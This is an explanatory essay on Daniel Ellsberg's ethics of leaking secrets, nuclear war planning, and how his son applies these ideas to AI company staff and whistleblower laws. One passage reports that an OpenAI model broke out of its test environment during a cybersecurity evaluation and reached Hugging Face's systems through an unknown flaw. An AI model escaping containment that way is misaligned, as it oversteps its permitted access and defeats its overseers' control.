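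In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Ellsberg said they knew it was, which would make their testimony perjury, but prosecutors never charged them with it. An insider can't be expected to wait for a conviction before deciding whether a secret hides a crime, so strong evidence of lying should be enough.

The part of the rule about deaths is less simple than Ellsberg suggested, because American cigarette packets had carried health warnings since 1966 and smokers already knew of some danger. They knew less about how well the companies understood addiction. A smoker who believes he can stop whenever he likes has not agreed to the same risk as one who knows he may be unable to. Ellsberg added that the companies were selling to minors. On those grounds, silence did contribute to deaths from a risk that the victims had not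 fairly accepted.

The rule would release the two men only from secrecy about these matters, so it would not justify publishing a cigarette recipe or a colleague's personnel file. Williams's case is harder because he worked for the company's lawyers, and clients need to speak to lawyers in confidence. American courts already deny this protection to clients who use legal advice to commit a crime or fraud, so Ellsberg's principle is less radical here than it sounds.

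Ellsberg believed the tobacco disclosures may have saved countless lives. But smoking in the United States had been falling for decades, so it is hard to say how many lives they saved. He complained that the companies had made up for lost profits by selling more cigarettes abroad.

The rule doesn't cover whether an insider should try official channels first or how much to reveal. Ellsberg was stricter in practice. He took the Pentagon Papers to members of Congress before he went to the newspapers, and he kept the volumes on peace negotiations from the press.

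### Leakers who get it wrong

Ellsberg accepted that a leaker could misjudge the danger and get people hurt, but said insiders are generally as well placed to judge as anyone. That is plausible for someone like Wigand, who knew the research, but less so for an intelligence analyst who sees one part of an operation and can't tell which detail would identify a source.

Ellsberg's rule also fits badly with the actions of two people he defended. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 700,000 documents in 2010, far more than anyone could have read and weighed. Some revealed matters of obvious public interest, but the rule can't cover a document that the leaker has not examined. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, also took a vast number of files in 2013, though he asked journalists to select what to publish. The House intelligence committee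 concluded in 2016 that most of the files had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

Ellsberg told Wiblin that the government had not identified anyone physically harmed by either leak. The public record largely supports him on Manning. At her sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not name anyone who had died because of the disclosures. In 2020 a lawyer for the US government told a London court that some sources named in the files had disappeared, but that the government could not prove the leak was the cause. When WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim.

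The House committee reported that Snowden's leaks did tremendous damage to national security, but its public findings did not name an injured person either. Physical injury is a narrow test of harm. A leak can end an intelligence operation or frighten off future informants without leaving an identifiable victim, and the evidence of such damage may be secret. Ellsberg's claim was accurate as he worded it, but it doesn't show that the leaks did little harm.

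He also said he could not think of a leaker who had made dangers worse. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who contributed to the magazine *CounterSpy*, is at least one possible example. In 1975 gunmen in Athens killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief, after *CounterSpy* and then a local newspaper had printed his name. People still dispute whether the killers needed either publication to find him. Famous leaks are also a poor sample, because the public remembers those that exposed a scandal and forgets those that revealed nothing important. Ellsberg's comparison of a few celebrated leakers with secrets that had led to wars was similarly selective, since many secrets are dull and some protect people.

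### The Espionage Act

Williams and Wigand risked lawsuits, but a government employee who leaks risks prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, which Congress passed to catch spies. Prosecutors must generally show that the defendant wilfully gave information about national defence to someone not entitled to receive it. The Act makes no exception for giving it to the public, and each count carries a sentence of up to ten years.

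Ellsberg was the first person the government tried under the Espionage Act for informing the public. The judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the papers. A leaker who wants to stop a war can therefore end up with as little legal defence as one who wants money.

Ellsberg wanted Congress to create a public interest defence, which would let people charged with leaking tell the jury why the public needed the information. The two sides could then argue about the leak's benefits and harms. Critics worry that this would encourage every clearance holder to decide which secrets deserve protection, and that prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets to prove the damage. But leakers would still risk prison if the jury disagreed with them, which ought to discourage frivolous leaks.

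Canada has a narrower version. Since 2001, its secrecy law has included a public interest defence for people it permanently binds to secrecy. They must have disclosed the information to expose a crime, and must normally have tried official channels first. This fills one of the gaps in Ellsberg's rule, but it would not help someone who reveals a reckless policy that breaks no law, such as a war plan.

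The United States still has no such defence in 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, proposed a bill in 2020 to help leakers defend themselves in court, but it did not pass. The country also has no law like Britain's Official Secrets Act. Ellsberg said Congress had never passed one because the Constitution protects free speech, but Congress did pass a measure in 2000 that would have broadly criminalised leaking classified information. President Clinton vetoed it.

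Ellsberg tried to get the law tested again near the end of his life. In *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*, his youngest son, Michael, told Shapira that his father released some secret documents he still had and more or less dared the government to prosecute, but it did not.

Ellsberg also wanted limits on corporate nondisclosure agreements that conceal crimes. Some limits already existed. Since 2016, federal law has protected employees who give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. That protection would not cover sending documents to a newspaper.

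### Whether to take the job

Wiblin told Ellsberg that many of his listeners wanted to work in Congress, the military or the intelligence services. Ellsberg said that twenty or thirty years earlier he would have thought a security clearance almost essential for understanding nuclear policy. By 2018 he thought people could often do more good outside the executive branch.

His two reasons were that people on the inside tend to absorb the institution's values, and that more powerful interests overrule them when they do recommend something better. Robert Ellsberg, his eldest son, describes the first problem in his foreword to *Truth and Consequence* (2026), a collection of his father's writings. Organisations teach people to put loyalty to the boss or the team above their own ethics, and they divide up the work so that nobody feels responsible for the result. His father feared that good people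 could carry out a terrible plan.

Ellsberg credited outside pressure with the treaties against nuclear testing and with preventing perhaps a trillion dollars of wasted spending on missile defence. He admitted that outsiders had not been very effective either. Officials also have to negotiate any treaty, so these successes don't show that working outside government is better on its own.

Ellsberg's claim that insiders have a "negligible" chance of getting better policies adopted is too strong. Advisers working in secret inside the government persuaded President Johnson to change the standing orders for a full nuclear response, which probably removed one of the most dangerous instructions in the American system.

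Who holds a job also matters during a crisis. Michael Ellsberg recounts how American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Two of the three officers whose consent was needed wanted to fire it, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If conscientious people avoid such jobs, they leave them to people who may be more willing to fire. This is a serious objection to Daniel Ellsberg's advice, though it applies better to jobs that carry the power to refuse than to jobs writing memos that a superior can ignore.

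Ellsberg thought working for Congress was worthwhile if it helped Congress recover its power to investigate the executive. He also recommended that journalists and academics investigate arms companies, whose decisions he thought the public understood even less well than the Pentagon's. He thought anyone who joined the executive branch should learn what the institution had done in the past, and be prepared to lose their job, or even go to prison, to tell the truth about it. He said soldiers routinely accept sacrifices, and civilian officials should be ready to do the same.

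That is a lot to ask of someone with a mortgage and children, and willingness can fade over a career. Seeing someone else refuse may help. Ellsberg was fascinated by Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When two people posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. Ellsberg's turning point came in 1969, when he heard a young man named Randy Kehler say he was about to go to prison for resisting the draft. A leak may therefore matter partly because it shows other insiders that someone can refuse.

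Ellsberg would not advise anyone to join the government in order to leak. He found it hard to say this would be wrong, since it might save many lives, but it would mean lying about one's intentions from the start and amount to spying. This differs less than he suggested from joining with the private reservation he recommended, because an employer who knew about the reservation might not hire that person either. But someone with the reservation hopes never to have to break their promise, while someone who joins to leak plans to break it.

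After the interview, Wiblin read out an 80,000 Hours article about US government policy careers for people with scientific training, which he thought might interest listeners considering nuclear security. Ellsberg had advised against much of that path during the interview.

### The war plan he improved

Ellsberg's own career is a hard test of his advice. In 1961 he asked how many people the existing plan for general nuclear war would kill, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff produced a graph that rose to 600 million deaths. The plan would have destroyed every Soviet and Chinese city of more than 100,000 people, and his son Michael says it had no option for attacking the Soviet Union alone. Ellsberg kept his clearances because he believed he could best prevent such destruction from inside the government. He drafted new guidance for the Kennedy administration, which Michael says the administration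 largely adopted. The planners calculated that the revised plan would still kill about 100 million people.

On those figures, his work would have helped save 500 million lives in a war. Yet Michael Ellsberg says his father came to regard taking part in the process as "the most shameful thing he ever did". He thought a system prepared to kill civilians on that scale was evil, and that improving it did not excuse working for it.

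Someone who judges by consequences might disagree. If the estimates were right, the new plan reduced expected deaths unless it made war more than six times as likely. A less horrifying plan might make leaders somewhat more willing to fight, but an increase that large seems improbable. However, the estimates left out the effects of smoke. If the revised plan would still have burned enough cities to cause nuclear winter, it would have saved far fewer lives than estimated, and even a small increase in the chance of war could have outweighed that benefit. Ellsberg could not have known this in 1961, because scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s.

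Ellsberg could have leaked the graph. A secret plan to kill 600 million people meets his later standard of enormously reckless behaviour, and publishing the graph might have forced a debate, which his new guidance never did. He eventually copied thousands of pages about nuclear war planning and meant to release them after the Pentagon Papers. His brother hid them in a rubbish dump, but a tropical storm scattered them, and the public waited decades to learn much of what they contained.

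## How his account was applied to AI and other risks

Ellsberg said almost nothing about AI in the interview. Near the end of the transcript, he listed it with nuclear weapons, climate change, genetic engineering and biological warfare. He said anyone confident of surviving them all must be ignorant of human nature, crazy, or paid by people who make such things. He thought survival "unlikely, very unlikely, but not impossible". He didn't explain how AI might cause a catastrophe or say how likely each danger was. He was pessimistic because of what he had seen people do to stay in power, but he still had some hope because events like the fall of the Berlin Wall had once looked impossible.

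Ellsberg did apply his argument about secrecy outside the military. He said Exxon had lied for decades about what it knew of the effects of carbon dioxide, much as the cigarette makers had lied about smoking. Later research supports his claim about Exxon. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that the company's own scientists had forecast global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public. Ellsberg didn't think everyone in such a company was a liar. He suspected that some tobacco executives had persuaded themselves that their critics were on a witch-hunt, and remarked, "You can believe anything that your job depends on." This remark applies to AI more easily than most of what he told Wiblin, because it is about people's dependence on their jobs rather than about weapons.

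### Responses to the interview and the book

Few people seem to have written about the episode itself. Giving Compass, a website for donors, summarised it and pointed readers to an article on how AI could make nuclear war more likely. The book drew longer responses, including two reviews by members of the effective-altruism community.

One reviewer traced the danger to tangled incentives and concluded that almost nobody involved was evil. Each armed service wanted a bigger budget and supplied intelligence that helped decide how much it got. Pacific commanders wanted a real part in any general war, so they insisted on attacking China as well as the Soviet Union. Air Force planners wanted no delay, so every bomber carried the same authorisation code in an envelope. When Ellsberg showed officials how a catastrophe could happen, they would agree with him, but nothing would change. The reviewer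 thought secrecy had removed the usual remedy, because people with a reason to object never saw the whole system.

The other reviewer, who also doubted Ellsberg's certainty about nuclear winter, saw a failure of institutional design. The book describes planners who calculated to the second when each bomb should explode, so that no bomber would fly into another's blast. One admitted he had thought about how bad weather and late take-offs would ruin the timing, but he had orders to do the calculations. The reviewer doubted that governments could manage thousands of weapons for decades with few enough mistakes. The reviewer also thought biological warfare and unfriendly AI were at least comparable to nuclear war in expected harm.

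These diagnoses suggest different remedies. Laws and outside scrutiny can correct bad incentives, but if no institution is reliable enough, it is safer to give institutions fewer dangerous things to manage. Ellsberg wanted both remedies for nuclear weapons, and people worried about AI now argue for both.

The podcast has since turned to AI. In 2018 Wiblin introduced it as a show about the world's most pressing problems. In July 2024 it still ran an episode on a North Korean nuclear attack between two on AI, according to the list on EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* page. 80,000 Hours now advertises the show as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

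In a later 80,000 Hours episode, *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They consider whether it could let one country attack another without fear of retaliation, by locating all of the other's weapons at once, disabling its command network or improving missile defences. The first possibility matters most for Ellsberg's plan, which relied on submarines staying hidden. Even a mistaken belief that a rival could find them might make leaders quicker to launch on warning.

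### Michael Ellsberg's appeal to AI staff

Ellsberg's son Michael applied his father's ideas to AI most directly, in the conversation that Shapira released on 29 November 2025. Michael had raised the subject with his father in 2023, the year Daniel died. Daniel neither accepted nor dismissed the danger, and said, "This isn't my field." Michael thinks he could have persuaded him by now, but that is a guess, so the argument should be attributed to Michael and not to Daniel.

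Michael told Shapira that within days of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in August 1964, his father, Daniel, and others at the Pentagon knew the public account was false. The government later presented each increase in troops as though it might be enough, while even the hawks inside thought the war would need about 500,000 troops. Daniel did not start copying the Pentagon Papers until October 1969. From this history, Michael concludes that if AI company staff know of internal estimates showing much greater danger than their chief executive admits, they owe the public a warning.

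He also argues that anyone who believes they are building something with even a 10% chance of ending humanity should stop, take a pay cut if necessary, and say why. He accepts that the company would replace them, but thinks a resignation matters because people believe insiders who have given up money. Michael himself puts the chance of doom at 99% if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

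A duty to reveal a hidden estimate is different from a duty to quit. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". An employee who agrees with him has no hidden estimate to reveal, though Michael would probably still want that employee to leave.

An internal estimate of AI risk is also weaker evidence than the graph Daniel Ellsberg saw in 1961. The Joint Chiefs had a list of targets, bombs of known power and population figures. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 10% has no comparable data and is mostly giving a personal judgement, which other well-informed people may not share. Michael's argument is stronger when the secret is something the company has observed, such as a failed safety test or an incident it has covered up.

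### How far AI companies resemble the nuclear establishment

Fear of a rival is common to the nuclear arms race and the AI race. Michael hears AI companies say that a competitor will build the technology if they don't, and Americans say the same of China. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, staff at both companies complain that their managers put winning this race above safety. The Soviet missile lead was imaginary, but the AI companies' rivals are real and sell competing products, so better intelligence would not end the AI race. Michael thinks only an international treaty could.

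There is also evidence that the companies dislike the race. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. It is hard to imagine the Air Force of 1961 doing that. Still, a company gives up little by asking everyone to slow down until it has to slow down first.

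The comparison is weakest on time, because a president might have minutes to decide whether to launch, while an AI company chooses its own release dates and can change them. OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, according to KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Companies face commercial pressure to release quickly, but they still have weeks or months to reconsider.

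That may not help once a model can act by itself. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any executive having to make a decision under pressure.

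Profit probably explains more about AI than about nuclear weapons. AI companies sell directly to the public, and many of their employees own shares that could make them rich. Yet Ellsberg's remark about people believing what their jobs depend on doesn't fully explain their behaviour. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of scientists who poisoned themselves with substances they thought safe, but describes AI companies as a more complicated case. Several of their leaders openly say the technology is dangerous but continue to build it.

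People who keep building AI may think its benefits, such as possible cures for diseases, are worth the risk. They need not be caught up in institutional insanity to make that judgement. Michael admits that AI has improved his own life and calls this a real difference from Vietnam, where he sees almost no benefit to anyone. Nuclear missiles also lack AI's everyday uses, such as helping people write letters or find bugs in programs. The judgement that AI is worth the risk could still be badly wrong, and most of the people exposed to the danger have had no say in it, as with the Trinity test.

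Michael also borrows his father's question about how many fingers are on the button. He objects to Mark Zuckerberg's idea of giving everyone a personal superintelligence, because 1 or 2% of people are sociopaths. The parallel depends on whether such a system would obey a murderous request and whether other people's systems could stop it. The cases also differ in that presidents hid the delegation of nuclear authority, while AI companies advertise how widely they distribute their products.

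Ellsberg's complaint that the Pentagon never studied the smoke its own bombs would cause applies less well to AI. Researchers inside and outside the companies publish a great deal about AI's dangers, and anyone can test a model that is on sale. For unreleased models, though, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer discloses. Researchers also have no agreed way to turn test results into the probability of a catastrophe. Nuclear modellers agree on what they are trying to measure, even though they disagree about how high smoke would rise.

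The best evidence for Michael's view of the gap between private and public estimates is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. People who contact a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues, but it is hard to dismiss so many sources.

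However, AI companies have publicly warned that AI is dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the companies lousy messengers on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Exxon played down a danger that its scientists had forecast, whereas AI executives keep building products that they say might kill everyone. Any secret worth leaking is more likely to be about a particular unreleased model than about whether AI is dangerous.

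### Whether to stay inside

Vasily Arkhipov's refusal is a reason to keep conscientious people in nuclear jobs, and the case against resigning from an AI company is similar. If cautious researchers leave, the company can hire less cautious ones. Competitors will also continue if a cautious company drops out, so some people who fear AI want at least one safety-minded company among the leaders.

Shapira said he had heard this from an Anthropic employee, who was glad the company was at the forefront because Amodei would "do something" when AI became superintelligent. The employee could not say what Amodei would do. That is a poor justification for speeding up the technology, but it is not a reason to criticize someone whose job is to find faults in a model before its release. OpenAI's delay suggests that safety concerns inside a company can sometimes affect what it does.

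People who leave can have influence too. Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that his post went viral and that public attention to the danger surged within days, helped by the chief executives' own statements. In October, KOA reported that David Robinson had left OpenAI's safety staff and published an essay calling for standards like those in the nuclear industry. Coxon's case supports Michael's belief that people listen to insiders who quit, although attention alone doesn't make a model safer.

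The choice therefore depends on the job. Someone who can delay a dangerous release has a good reason to stay, and someone whose work mainly makes models more powerful has a much weaker one. But staying is useful only if people can object without losing their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch she thought risky. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether the firing was retaliation, and that this uncertainty is itself a warning to other staff. After further firings, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers for a living and so is not a neutral observer, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had shown why self-policing was dangerous.

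### Protection for AI whistleblowers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act.

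The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Their request fills a gap in Ellsberg's rule about secrecy promises.

Some companies changed their policies. According to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against staff who raised safety concerns. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements were illegal. The regulator has not announced any action. By March 2026 AIWI and a partner organisation had documented 22 whistleblowing cases at leading AI companies, and in 16 of them the whistleblower was anonymous.

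California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, explains that the law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and submit a report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. The reports on internal use go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from the state's public records law, so they do little to inform the public.

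The law protects staff who report a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer who discovered such a risk while doing other work might not be protected. Experts convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted narrower wording while negotiating with industry in the final weeks.

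Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for relying heavily on this small group. A company must report its assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but it does not have to give specifics or update the assessment when it discovers a new danger. Until harm occurs, the duty to speak up about a specific danger therefore falls on the employees who know about it.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That threshold is much lower than California's, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion. A warning about the Hugging Face break-in would have had a good chance of meeting the bill's threshold, but would probably have fallen short of California's. Gitau,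 Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Grassley's bill has support from both parties and from 22 outside groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it stalled in committee, so in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, which gives the amendment a better chance than most AI legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable in September for voting on three other AI bills, and President Trump opposed regulation. The defence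 bill was still before Congress in early October.

SB 53 and Grassley's bill cover AI employees' reports to government officials and to certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to newspapers like Ellsberg's. An employee who followed Michael Ellsberg's advice and gave the public a secret risk estimate could still lose their job and face a lawsuit.
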